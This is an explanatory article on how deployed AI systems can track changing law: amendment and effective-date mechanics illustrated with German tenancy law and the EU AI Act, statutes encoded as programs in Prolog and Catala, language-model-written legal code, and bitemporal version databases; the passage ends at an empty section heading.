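# Keeping deployed AI systems compliant when the law changes

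## How law changes and what an AI system must know to follow it

The laws that apply to an AI system often change while it is in use, whether it gives legal advice, prepares tax returns or manages flats for a landlord. Parliaments amend, postpone and repeal statutes, and courts reinterpret existing wording. Keeping the system compliant takes legal work to settle which wording governs which events, and engineering work to get new wording to the system in time. One long-standing approach is to write legal rules as computer programs. A newer one is to use language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which can work from the ordinary text of a statute.

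A small change in German tenancy law shows most of what can go wrong. When a landlord terminates a tenancy, the tenant can object on grounds of hardship and demand that the tenancy continue. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required the tenant to object in writing, which normally means on paper with a handwritten signature. Since January 1, 2025, it has required only "text form", a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough.

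*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models handle amended German statutes, builds a test case on this change. Landlord V gives tenant M notice on February 10, 2025. M cannot find another flat and objects by email on February 20. V rejects the objection because no hand-signed letter has arrived. V is wrong, though the same rejection would have been correct two months earlier. The dispute concerns only the form of the objection. According to the German legal reference service Haufe, a landlord who still wants the tenant out after an objection has to sue for eviction, and the court then weighs the tenant's hardship against the landlord's interests.

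### From bill to repeal

The new wording of section 574b began as one line in a long bill. On March 15, 2024, the federal government sent its draft, the Bundesregierung's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024) (Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act), to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, passed it on September 26. This step, called enactment, did not yet bind anyone. The adopted text, the Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), still has blanks for many of its dates, with notes on what to insert once they are known.

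The dates were missing because they depended on publication. The Federal President signed the act on October 23, and the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published it on October 29 as the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024). The act enters into force on the first day of the quarter after publication (article 74), so the new section 574b took effect on January 1, 2025. If the act had been published in January instead, the date would have been April 1, and M's email would have failed. Even someone who knew in September exactly what the Bundestag had decided could not yet have known the date.

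January 1, 2025 is also only the default effective date. Article 74 has twelve further paragraphs of exceptions for particular parts of the act. The earliest exception is for new rules on running and funding the state's online pension overview, which took effect from January 1, 2024, ten months before the gazette published them. The latest takes effect on January 1, 2030, when a "may" in the social insurance code becomes a "must". A database with a single effective date for the whole act would be wrong about many of its provisions.

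An AI system must distinguish the date a provision enters into force from its date of application, when its duties begin to bind. The two dates usually coincide, but in this act they differed for the records that taxpayers must keep on transfer prices, the prices that related companies charge each other. The new wording entered into force on October 30, 2024, the day after publication, but it applies only from January 1, 2025. Until then, taxpayers had to follow the wording of December 31, 2022. In November 2024, a system that looked up the text in force would therefore have given the wrong answer.

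Legal provisions change most often by amendment, and the way amendments are drafted causes trouble for both machines and people. The amending act's only text on the tenant's objection is an instruction to replace the word "schriftlich" (in writing) in the first sentence of section 574b(1) with "in Textform". The instruction doesn't mention a tenant, landlord or objection. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a critical survey of legal search systems, describes this as standard drafting, in which the amending statute typically contains the new wording but not the wording it replaces. Someone then has to work the change into the existing provision to produce the consolidated text, which is the version people read. To recover the wording at an earlier date, they have to find every amendment up to that date and apply them in order.

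Different organizations consolidate statutes, and their versions are not always official. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form. Prior and colleagues took their versions, and the dates each was in force, from buzer.de, a private website whose consolidations are unofficial. Any AI system that answers questions about older German law is likely to depend on databases like this one, and would inherit their mistakes.

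Express repeal is the clearest way for a provision to end. Article 73 of the same act, for example, repeals a March 1990 regulation on craft cooperatives, an East German law that the unification treaty had kept in force. This kind of repeal, which lawyers call abrogation, ends a rule from a given date and leaves its earlier effects in place, whereas annulment cancels a rule as if it had never been valid. Other endings are harder to spot. De Martim lists the expiry of temporary statutes, suspension, declarations of invalidity and tacit repeal, in which a later rule displaces an earlier one without the earlier one being expressly repealed. With tacit repeal there may be no recorded end date, and de Martim advises that software should flag the matter and leave the conclusion to a lawyer.

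Even a perfect record of a law's wording misses some changes, because courts can change what a provision means without changing its text. De Martim gives the example of the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution, whose wording has not changed since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the clause did not prevent the state from imprisoning people once an appeal court had convicted them, before the judgment became final. The court reversed itself in 2009, returned to its 1991 position in 2016, and went back to its 2009 position in 2019. Software that looks for changes in statute texts would have missed all of these reversals.

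### Which version governs which facts

Most provisions exist in several versions, so each dispute requires deciding which one applies. By default, a new rule governs what happens after it takes effect, and the old rule still governs what happened before, because people can only comply with rules that exist when they act. This principle, called non-retroactivity, is strictest in criminal law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bars states from punishing conduct that was not an offence when it was committed, and from imposing a heavier penalty than the one in force at that time.

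A second case from Prior and colleagues shows why old versions of a law stay in use. On March 3, 2017 a police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech. The officer orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty and available. At that time section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure reserved the order to a judge unless delay would endanger the investigation, so the order was unlawful. On August 24, 2017 a new version came into effect that lets the police order the sample themselves for certain traffic offences. The old version still applies to this motorist, however many years pass, but a lawyer who opens the code today reads a text under which the officer did nothing wrong.

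Non-retroactivity has exceptions. The best known, also in Article 15, gives offenders the benefit of a later statute that lowers the penalty. Courts also commonly apply new procedural rules to cases already under way, unless the legislature has provided otherwise. Outside criminal law, a legislature can backdate a rule within constitutional limits, as the Bundestag did with the pension overview.

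More often the legislature writes a transitional rule, which sets how far back the new version applies, or how long the old one stays in force, in particular cases. The relief act has both kinds. It cuts how long businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, and the shorter period also applies to old invoices if the ten years had not run out by the end of 2024. For banks, insurers and securities firms, the shorter period applies later, and only to documents whose old period is still running on January 1, 2026. The act also abolishes the rules for inquiries by Germany's maritime boards, but inquiries that had begun before January 1, 2025 continue under those rules.

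The act also relaxed a form requirement for commercial leases, but the transition was more complicated. Leases made before January 1, 2025 stayed under the old wording up to and including January 1, 2026, unless the parties agreed to change the lease during 2025. In that case, the new wording applied from the day of that agreement. Two neighbouring shops with identical original leases could therefore fall under different rules in the summer of 2025 because one of them had renegotiated. To apply the right rule, an AI system would need the history of each lease as well as the text of the law.

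No transitional rule covers tenant M. The Bundesgesetzblatt text has one for commercial leases and one for farm leases, but none for section 574b. The ordinary principle therefore applies, and the relevant event is M's objection. Prior and colleagues apply the version in effect when M objected, however old the tenancy is. Later amendments don't change this result unless the legislature expressly makes them retroactive. On July 1, 2026, the government sent the Bundestag another tenancy bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Even if it passes, without such a provision an email of February 20, 2025 remains subject to the law of February 2025.

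### Where an AI agent gets its law

An AI agent is an AI system that plans its own steps toward a goal and acts directly on the world, for example by sending emails, filing forms or making payments. An agent's error about the law can therefore become an illegal act before a person has looked at it. A chatbot that is wrong about section 574b misinforms V, but an agent that manages V's flats and makes the same mistake might reject M's email and start preparing the eviction.

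Most current agents run on a language model, and what the model has learned about law is stored in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed until the model is trained again. Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2024 may have learned the requirement of a signed letter from many guides for tenants, but it can have seen at most the draft of the new rule. A later cutoff only partly helps, because most of what people have written on the subject still describes the old rule. Prior and colleagues cite other researchers who found a similar pattern in medicine, where models often gave outdated answers because older literature dominated the training data.

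Legal content can also reach the model as text at run time. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question comes in, and giving them to the model together with the question. The documents may come from a curated database or from a web search. When section 574b changes, whoever maintains the collection can add the new version without retraining the model. The collection also has to keep the old version, because the system needs it for an objection made in 2024, and something has to pick the right version for the date of the facts.

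Finally, the rule can sit in a separate program that the agent consults. For M's case, a programmer would write a condition that requires a signature if the tenant objected before January 1, 2025, and otherwise accepts text form. Such a program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect it, but a programmer has to update it when the law is amended. Real systems mix these arrangements, which can conflict when the weights hold the old rule and the retrieved text holds the new one.

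Law-following AI is the most ambitious use of legal content in agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines law-following AIs as agents designed to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements and to be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter definition, an agent that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The term also refers to the research field and to the policy proposal that the law should require this design in certain settings, above all in government. In much of the earlier scholarship, programmers were expected to hard-code a small, fixed set of rules before deployment. The 2025 article instead starts from models that read the law as text, and it lists "tracking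 relevant changes to the law" among the core tasks for a future agent. Whether such agents are desirable is disputed, but they could not be law-following without tracking these changes.

An agent can apply the wrong version of a rule in two ways. It can apply a superseded rule to new facts, as when it treats M's email of February 20, 2025 as void because it lacks a signature. Or it can apply a new rule to old facts, as when it accepts an email that a tenant sent on December 20, 2024. Prior and colleagues, who measured both errors in commercial models, call the first "post-cutoff staleness" and the second "recency bias". The first name is a little narrow, since even an agent with an excellent model makes the same mistake if its database or rule program is out of date.

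The second error gets less attention but can do as much damage. Always giving the agent the newest text, the obvious fix for the first error, reliably causes the second. If the landlord's notice mentioned the right to object, the tenant must object at least two months before the notice period ends, and the landlord can reject an objection just for being late. A tenant whose agent treated the December email as valid might not learn of the defect until after that deadline.

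## Writing statutes as programs

The form requirement in M's case could be encoded as one condition, but a statute has hundreds of provisions that refer to one another. Researchers began turning statutes into executable law decades before language models could process legal text. Executable law is legal rules written as a program that computes their consequences for given facts. The researchers' experience matters for AI agents because an agent that consults such a program inherits every choice its programmers made.

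### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

The best-known early example came from Imperial College London. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the method. The team used Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes rules and facts and the computer works out what follows from them.

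A Prolog rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) of the act makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled there. Slightly reworded, the rule for this subsection is:

```
X becomes a British citizen on date D under section 1(1)
  if  X's place of birth is in the United Kingdom
  and X's date of birth is D
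  and D is January 1, 1983 or later
  and X has a qualifying parent on D
```

Two further rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled residents. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition, first from other rules and stored facts, then by asking the user. The user can ask why a question matters and see the chain of rules that led to it. By December 1983, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The complete act came to about 500 rules, too many for that machine.

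The first version of this rule had no date or section number in its conclusion. Both became necessary at section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if they are not citizens under the first two subsections. Section 47 required more extensive changes. The act treats a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but his later marriage to the mother can make a child legitimate. He can therefore legally become a parent years after the birth. The team had to add a date to the idea of parenthood and revise every rule that used it.

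Negation was harder still, because Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, an approach known as negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions, since it is reasonable to assume that an exception does not apply if nothing suggests it does. But it fails for section 1(2), which presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, Prolog cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it treats both as unqualified and denies citizenship to the children the section protects. The team got around this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, but only once both parents had been identified.

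The act also grants discretion and uses vague terms. One clause lets the Secretary of State treat a reference to twelve months as a reference to six years in special circumstances. Sadri wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to do this. For vague conditions such as good character, the program assumed that the condition held and included it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." In both cases the program shows where a decision is needed and leaves that decision to a person. An agent that repeated such an answer without the condition would overstate what the program had established.

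### Keeping the code parallel to the statute

As the program grew, some small changes were easy to make and others forced a major restructuring. Sergot and colleagues thought the difference was largely luck, depending on whether they had chosen a convenient concept at the start. That is tolerable in an experiment but a serious problem in a system that has to follow the law for years. Bench-Capon and Coenen wrote in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992) that frequent and unpredictable amendments had limited the practical use of such systems.

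Isomorphism means keeping a well-defined correspondence between the code and the legal text. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, require that every item in the program come from one identifiable unit of the source. A section may become several rules, but no rule may combine material from several sections. The code also preserves the statute's cross-references.

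The main argument for making code mirror its legal sources was easier maintenance, since a small change in one source should then need only a small change in one part of the code. Bench-Capon and Coenen were building a system to help staff at British Coal, the state mining company, handle compensation claims. The company expected as many as 100 changes a year, at unpredictable times: up to 25 relevant court judgments, up to 20 new statutory instruments, 10 technical instructions, 10 to 15 of its own policy decisions, and about 30 other changes, for example in medical opinion.

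The relief act's one-word change to section 574b shows why it makes sense to write a separate rule for each sentence of a statute. When a sentence is amended, the maintainer knows where to look. If a programmer has merged form and deadline into one efficient test, someone first has to work out which part of the test came from which sentence. Separate rules also let a lawyer check a piece of code against the provision it is supposed to represent.

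Marek Sergot, lead author of the Nationality Act paper, objected that legislation is often badly structured. After years of amendments, a statute may no longer reflect the real structure of its subject, and code that follows the statute closely would have the same flaw. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that legislatures will keep amending the badly structured text, so a programmer who reorganizes it will have to redo that work after each amendment. In practice they allowed one exception. Where officials work from a manual instead of the statute, the code can follow the manual, but then it can't be updated until someone revises the manual. Their reply is convincing for statutes that change often, but they admitted that experience with a single project proved little. Their pilot took six person-months, and two of its three developers had never built legal software.

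### Catala and its alternatives

In Catala, a programming language developed mainly at the French research institute Inria, the programmer copies a paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko worked with lawyers to design the language for laws that amount to a calculation, such as those on taxes and benefits (*Catala*, 2021).

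"Catala: A Programming Language for the Law" uses section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as its main example. The section exempts gains from selling one's home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exempt gain at $250,000. The next paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples who file jointly, and a later one removes the exemption if the seller already used it within the past two years. Statutes tend to state the general rule before the special cases, while ordinary programs usually test the special cases first. Catala therefore lets programmers write the general rule first and add exceptions where the law adds them.

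Internally, each value has the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c : v⟩, where v is the base value, c is the condition for using it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its result replaces the base value. If none applies, the result is v when c is true, and there is no result when c is false. If two exceptions apply, the program stops with an error, because either the programmer has made a mistake or the law contradicts itself. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. For a couple that meets the joint-return conditions, one exception applies and the cap is $500,000.

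To write the code, the team had to settle questions that a reader can easily miss. For example, a year counts as 365 days for this purpose under a tax regulation, so two years means 730 days, and the periods of ownership and residence do not have to overlap. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered only about 15% of section 121, though this part contains its core and most used exceptions.

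French family benefits were a larger test. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders, and the Catala version runs to about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Its results matched those of the official online simulator wherever the two could be compared. Merigoux and colleagues then read the simulator's source code and found that it omitted an exception for families with one child in overseas territories, to whom the income cap does not apply. The simulator's maintainers corrected the code after the team reported the error.

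The team also used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the core step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language. This proof does not show that the Catala code matches the statute. The team relies on lawyers to check that by reading the code, and the evidence that this works is weaker. In a small study, 18 law students with no programming experience read part of the section 121 code, into which the team had put a reversed comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of them had missed the error. Merigoux and colleagues still found the result encouraging after such a short introduction.

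The faulty simulator was built on OpenFisca, an open-source system for tax and benefit rules. Each tax or benefit is a Python formula that applies to a person or household for a given period, and rates and thresholds are stored separately by date. OpenFisca can run the formulas for a whole population at once, so governments can also use it to estimate what a reform would cost.

L4, developed at Singapore Management University, is for contracts and regulation as well as statutes. It has built-in ways to state who must do what by when, and what follows if they do not. Blawx, created by the Canadian lawyer Jason Morris, replaces typed code with visual blocks that users fit together beside the legal text. Its engine belongs to the same family as Prolog, so Blawx can also explain how it reached an answer.

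### The tenant rule as code

Section 574b fits the pattern of a base rule with exceptions. In simplified pseudocode, with each rule under the sentence it comes from, the form and deadline for M's objection look like this:

```
Section 574b(1), first sentence
  The objection has the required form: NO
    exception: YES if the tenant objected before January 1, 2025
               and did so in writing
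    exception: YES if the tenant objected on or after January 1, 2025
               and did so at least in text form

Section 574b(2), first sentence
  The landlord may refuse the objection as late: NO
    exception A: YES if the tenant objected less than two months
                 before the end of the tenancy

Section 574b(2), second sentence
    exception to A: NO if the landlord failed to explain in good time
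                    the right to object, its form and its deadline,
                    and the tenant objected by the first eviction hearing
```

The second exception applies to M's email of February 20, 2025, so the form is valid. Neither exception applies to the email of December 20, 2024, so the answer stays "no".

Even this short program leaves questions open. If the tenancy ends on April 30, two months earlier would be February 30, so the programmer needs a rule for dates that do not exist. The Civil Code's general provisions on time limits cover such dates, but someone who encodes only section 574b will not see those provisions. "In good time" has no fixed meaning, so a person has to judge it. The program also leaves out the weighing of hardship, so an agent could not use it to predict who will keep the flat.

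### When trained people encode the same text

Encoding a statute involves interpretation, so two competent people can write different programs from the same text. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested this in a two-week experiment with provisions of the Australian Copyright Act 1968. There were three coders, all legally trained, according to the magazine Research Features. They read some provisions differently and produced different programs.

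Witt and colleagues then checked the coding by hand and with software, mainly to see whether it followed the conventions of the programming language. These checks made the coders' rules significantly more similar, so some of the disagreement had been about coding style, which a team can fix with shared conventions. According to a 2026 paper on Korean law discussed below, an earlier study by members of the same group found that coders coded the act differently unless they first agreed on key terms.

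The remaining difficulties were legal. One was syntactic ambiguity, where the grammar of a sentence allows more than one logical structure. Bench-Capon and Coenen give the abstract example of a person who qualifies if "he is Q or R and S". Someone who is only Q qualifies if this means "Q, or both R and S", but not if it means "S, and either Q or R". The coders also had to decide how a provision depended on other parts of the act and on texts outside it. Checking the code for consistency cannot settle such questions, and coders who agree may share the same mistake.

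Results like these have led some researchers away from literal translation and toward explicit methods of interpretation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who encoded a 2019 Australian statute on financial products, describe this shift. Programmers can still keep the code parallel to the statute, with one rule per provision, and record which reading they chose and why. That record also helps when a court later chooses a different reading.

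### Programs written by language models

Encoding legislation is slow, and there is a lot of it. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2021), in *Representing legislative Rules as Code*, counted nearly 1.8 million sections of legislation on AustLII, the free Australian legal database that they help run. Language models could make encoding on this scale practical if the programs they wrote were reliable.

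Early results were modest. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested models that translated both tax statutes and the facts of cases into logic programs, without expert translations to copy. All the larger models solved at least 10% of the cases this way. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better in this setting than in any other the paper tested. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better.

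Telling the model what inputs and outputs the program should have helps. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared model-written programs with 95 that experts had built for the Dutch Environment and Planning Act. Supplying this information made the structure of the programs 37% to 54% more similar to the experts' versions. Labels marking the role of each phrase in the legal text added little. However, similar structure did not guarantee the same decisions, and some of the differences were valid simplifications. Tests therefore need to compare the programs' decisions as well as their structure.

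The expert's program may itself be wrong, so a high score is hard to interpret. Bae (2026) examined this problem in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, using a Korean rule that decides whether a company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise. The status brings tax and other benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they have it. Bae collected 10,901 such statements for 2015 to 2023, wrote a program for the rule and asked four language models to write their own.

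Given exactly the provisions it needed, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' own statements in only 89.0%. Bae's program agreed with those statements in 89.1% of cases, so a model that copied it perfectly would have matched them barely more often. Without any legal text, Gemini's programs still agreed with Bae's in 93.9% of cases and with the companies' statements in 86.6%. Supplying the law therefore raised agreement with Bae's program by 5 percentage points and agreement with the companies' statements by 2.4.

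The companies' statements can also be wrong, since a company can misread the law or repeat last year's sentence. Bae's program also leaves out rules on ownership, which seem to explain about a third of the disagreements in a sample. The remaining gap of 11% therefore does not measure legal error. The comparison still shows that agreement with one person's encoding can make a model look more reliable than it is.

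A transitional provision was harder for the models. Korea replaced its size limits in 2015, but companies that had qualified under the old ones kept their status until March 31, 2018. For these companies from 2015 to 2018, even when Gemini received the exact provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's in 92.2% of cases on average, and the worst program agreed in only 73.5%. When Gemini received only the current main text, without the transitional provision, it sometimes reached the right result by misapplying a general three-year grace period. The misapplied grace period gave the same answer as the transitional provision through 2017 but a different one afterwards, so tests covering only the earlier years would have missed the mistake.

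Models can also help find such weaknesses. Bae cites work by Vernie and Grabmair in which models write several encodings of the same EU provision, and a solver (a program that searches for inputs meeting given conditions) looks for facts on which the encodings disagree. A lawyer can then look at those cases first. The method misses errors that all the encodings share.

### Should official code be binding?

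Governments have taken up these methods under the name "rules as code", which means drafting or publishing rules in machine-executable form alongside the ordinary text. New Zealand's Better Rules project, which reported in 2018, had policy advisers, legislative drafters and programmers develop rules together. In 2020 an OECD report, *Cracking the Code*, proposed that governments issue official machine-readable versions of their rules so that businesses and agencies would not each have to make their own. In *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022) also listed projects in France, Canada and New South Wales, but judged government involvement tentative, with few running applications for the public to try.

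The legal status of such code is disputed. If it is only a guide, a business that relies on it can still break the law when the code is wrong. Binding code would remove that risk and give everyone the same answer. Mowbray and colleagues propose drafting legislation in a form both people and computers can read. AustLII's software can already convert some existing legislation into yscript, a programming language close to ordinary English. If the law and the code were the same text, no one could make a mistake in translating one into the other.

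Matthew Waddington, deputy head of Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, thinks the code a government publishes should only represent the legislation, not apply it automatically. Coding a bill can also reveal gaps and ambiguities while drafters can still fix them, even if nobody runs the code on a real case.

The strongest argument against binding code is that encoding a law requires interpreting it. Part of the Korean transitional provision has two plausible readings, which lead to different results for 78 companies in Bae's data. No court or ministry has chosen between them. The companies' statements support one reading in 130 of 189 cases, but a court could still adopt the other. A binding program would have fixed one reading in advance, perhaps without lawmakers noticing the choice. If the French simulator had been binding, its mistake about overseas families would have been the law until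 someone amended it.

Drafting law and code as one text avoids part of this problem, because the legislature would approve the logical structure itself, including which conditions an "and" connects. But vague terms would remain, and Mowbray and colleagues accept that people will still have to interpret them. Binding code is therefore most plausible for calculations with clear inputs, such as a benefit rate, and least plausible for rules like the hardship test in M's case. Where the code is only a guide, an agent that uses it also needs the statute, because the statute prevails if the two conflict.

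## Recording effective dates and past versions

The short program for section 574b gives correct answers because a programmer typed January 1, 2025 into two of its conditions. A system that covers thousands of provisions needs its dates in a database, and one effective date per rule is soon not enough. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), a dossier built from official EU data, lists five dates for the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and was to apply in stages, on four dates between February 2025 and August 2027. In July 2026, the EU changed the most important of these dates a few days before it arrived.

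A database therefore has to record two kinds of time separately. Valid time is the period during which a version has legal effect. Record time, which database researchers call "transaction time", is when the database stored a piece of information about the law. The two differ whenever a legislature backdates a rule or an editor enters an amendment late.

### The version query

The basic question to such a database takes three inputs, a provision p, a date t and a record date u:

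```
V(p, t, u) = the version of p in force on date t,
             according to what the database had recorded by date u
```

The database stores every version as an entry with two intervals. The first runs from the day the version takes effect to the day it stops applying. The second covers the days on which the database listed the entry as correct. V retrieves the entry on p whose first interval contains t and whose second contains u. The maintainer never overwrites an entry. When new information arrives, the maintainer closes the old entry's second interval and adds new entries.

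A lawyer can look up the law on a past date using t alone, but explaining an old decision also requires the record date. If an agent gave bad advice in June, an auditor will want to know whether it misread a correct entry or the entry was missing at the time. The auditor can't tell from a database that overwrites its entries, because it keeps only the latest record of what the law was in June.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

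The AI Act's main duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on lifts, so an AI safety component in a lift can also be high-risk. Article 9 requires a risk management system for both groups.

Article 113 sets the dates for these duties. The text that the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024 gave only intervals, 24 months after entry into force in general and 36 months for the product group. The published act replaced these with August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027. Software that added 24 months to the date of entry into force, August 1, 2024, would get August 1, 2026, which is a day too early.

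The European Commission proposed a postponement on November 19, 2025. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers split it off from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before August 2, 2026. They made it by six days. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27. It changed the dates as follows:

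| High-risk systems | Original date of application | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Suppose a database takes in every act on the day of its publication. Until July 23, 2026 it has one entry for Article 113, with the original wording and no end date. On July 24 the maintainer closes that entry and adds two:

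| Wording of Article 113 | In force | Held to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | From August 1, 2024, no known end | July 12, 2024 to July 23, 2026 |
| Original | August 1, 2024 to July 26, 2026 | From July 24, 2026 |
| Amended | From July 27, 2026, no known end | From July 24, 2026 |

Three queries show how the entries work together:

```
V(Article 113, August 10, 2026, July 10, 2026) = original wording
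V(Article 113, August 10, 2026, July 30, 2026) = amended wording
V(Article 113, July 20, 2026,   July 30, 2026) = original wording
```

Under the first result, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must comply with Article 9 from August 10, 2026. Under the second, it has until December 2, 2027. The third query has the later record date, but it returns the original wording because it is for a day before the Omnibus entered into force.

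The first answer matched the law on record but turned out to be wrong about August. The Parliament and the Council had both approved the new dates by July 10, and a good lawyer would have mentioned them. V covers only published law, and any answer about a future date is provisional because the EU could postpone the duties again. A system that gives advice on deadlines should therefore also track pending bills and clearly mark them as not yet law.

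Copies of Article 113 on the web show the same split. *Art. 113 AI Act*, from the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, has the original dates and is labeled "As of" July 12, 2024 and "Retrieved" June 18, 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* takes its text from the official consolidation of July 27, 2026. Both are correct copies of an official source. DATUREX's retrieval date is a simple form of record time, and it lets a reader see that the copy is older than the Omnibus.

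Parts of a single article in the amended act can also apply from different dates. Article 5 has banned certain AI practices since February 2, 2025. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These additions entered into force on July 27, 2026 but have applied only since December 2. Article 6 also has more than one date, because the Omnibus exempts its fifth paragraph from the postponement.

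Article 9 raises a different problem because the same wording takes effect at different times for different systems. If a company put the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that model only after its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A date field can't record all these conditions. The database can return the right wording of Articles 111 and 113, but a person or a rule program must apply it to the system's history.

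### Four ways to store versions

Akoma Ntoso is an international standard for marking up parliamentary, legislative and court documents in XML, a format that labels each part of a text so that software can find it. An Akoma Ntoso file can identify every article and paragraph and link a changed provision to the act that changed it. De Martim (2025) objects in *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* that these links are notes inside individual documents. Publishers typically store each past state of a law as a separate consolidated document, so software has to reconstruct the history of a single article by going through the documents in order.

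The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives laws stable web addresses and a common set of descriptive fields, including separate fields for entry into force and applicability. Schema.org adapts the applicability field for ordinary websites as *legislationDateOfApplicability*, with the example of a text that comes into force today and becomes applicable in three months. Another field holds the date for which a description of the law is valid. In Schema.org's example for *legislationDateVersion*, which corresponds to the version query with t but without u, someone who looks up the National Insurance Contributions Act 2015 as it stood on April 7, 2016 gets the consolidation of April 12, 2015.

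De Martim criticizes ELI for describing relations between whole laws, such as "amends", with no separate entry for the legislative event that caused a change. An extension called ELI-Impact partly addresses this. According to the Publications Office of the European Union's *European Legislation Identifier (ELI)*, official journals can use it to describe in detail how an amendment affects the original or consolidated text. How much it helps depends on whether publishers fill it in.

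OpenFisca, the tax and benefit system behind the French simulator, stores dates in the program itself. Besides dated rates and thresholds, it allows several dated versions of a formula. In simplified form, the rule on M's objection would be:

```
def formula(tenant, period):
    return objected_in_writing

def formula_2025_01_01(tenant, period):
    return objected_at_least_in_text_form
```

OpenFisca runs the formula with the latest start date that is not after the period in question, so the December email fails and the February email passes. The program has no field for record time, but programmers usually keep such code in version control, which saves every earlier state with its date. To see what the program would have answered in June 2024, they can run the release from that month. This works well if the team updates the code soon after each amendment and notes which amendment prompted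 the update.

De Martim's own model comes closest to answering the full query. Every article, paragraph or smaller unit has a permanent identity and a chain of versions, with a legislative event connecting each version to the next. When wording changes, the event records the amending provision as its source, ends the old version and creates the new one. An insertion only creates a version, and a repeal only ends one. Passing an amending act is one large event made up of many smaller ones, and provisions the act does not change keep their existing versions.

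In this model, the software derives the period for which a version is valid from the events that created and ended the version, so nobody enters it by hand. If no event has ended the version, the period stays open. De Martim uses the example of Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, which lists social rights. On February 14, 2000, Constitutional Amendment 26 added the word "housing". That event ends the 1988 version of the sentence, creates the new one and identifies the instruction in the amendment that made the change. It also has a publication date, which serves as record time, and a separate property for the facts the rule may govern.

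For the AI Act, the source of the event would be Article 1(40) of the Omnibus and its target would be Article 113. An amendment to Article 113 can change when a duty starts without changing the text of the article that contains the duty. Even with this model, software that checks only Article 9 for new versions would miss the postponement, so someone has to record that Article 113 determines when Article 9 applies.

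The larger obstacle is filling the model with data. De Martim demonstrates it on selected amendments to one constitution, which has been amended more than a hundred times, and accepts that reliably extracting the events from ordinary legislative text is a significant practical challenge. The design is sound, but there is no evidence yet that anyone can keep the model accurate for a whole legal system.

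### Missing, conditional and backdated dates

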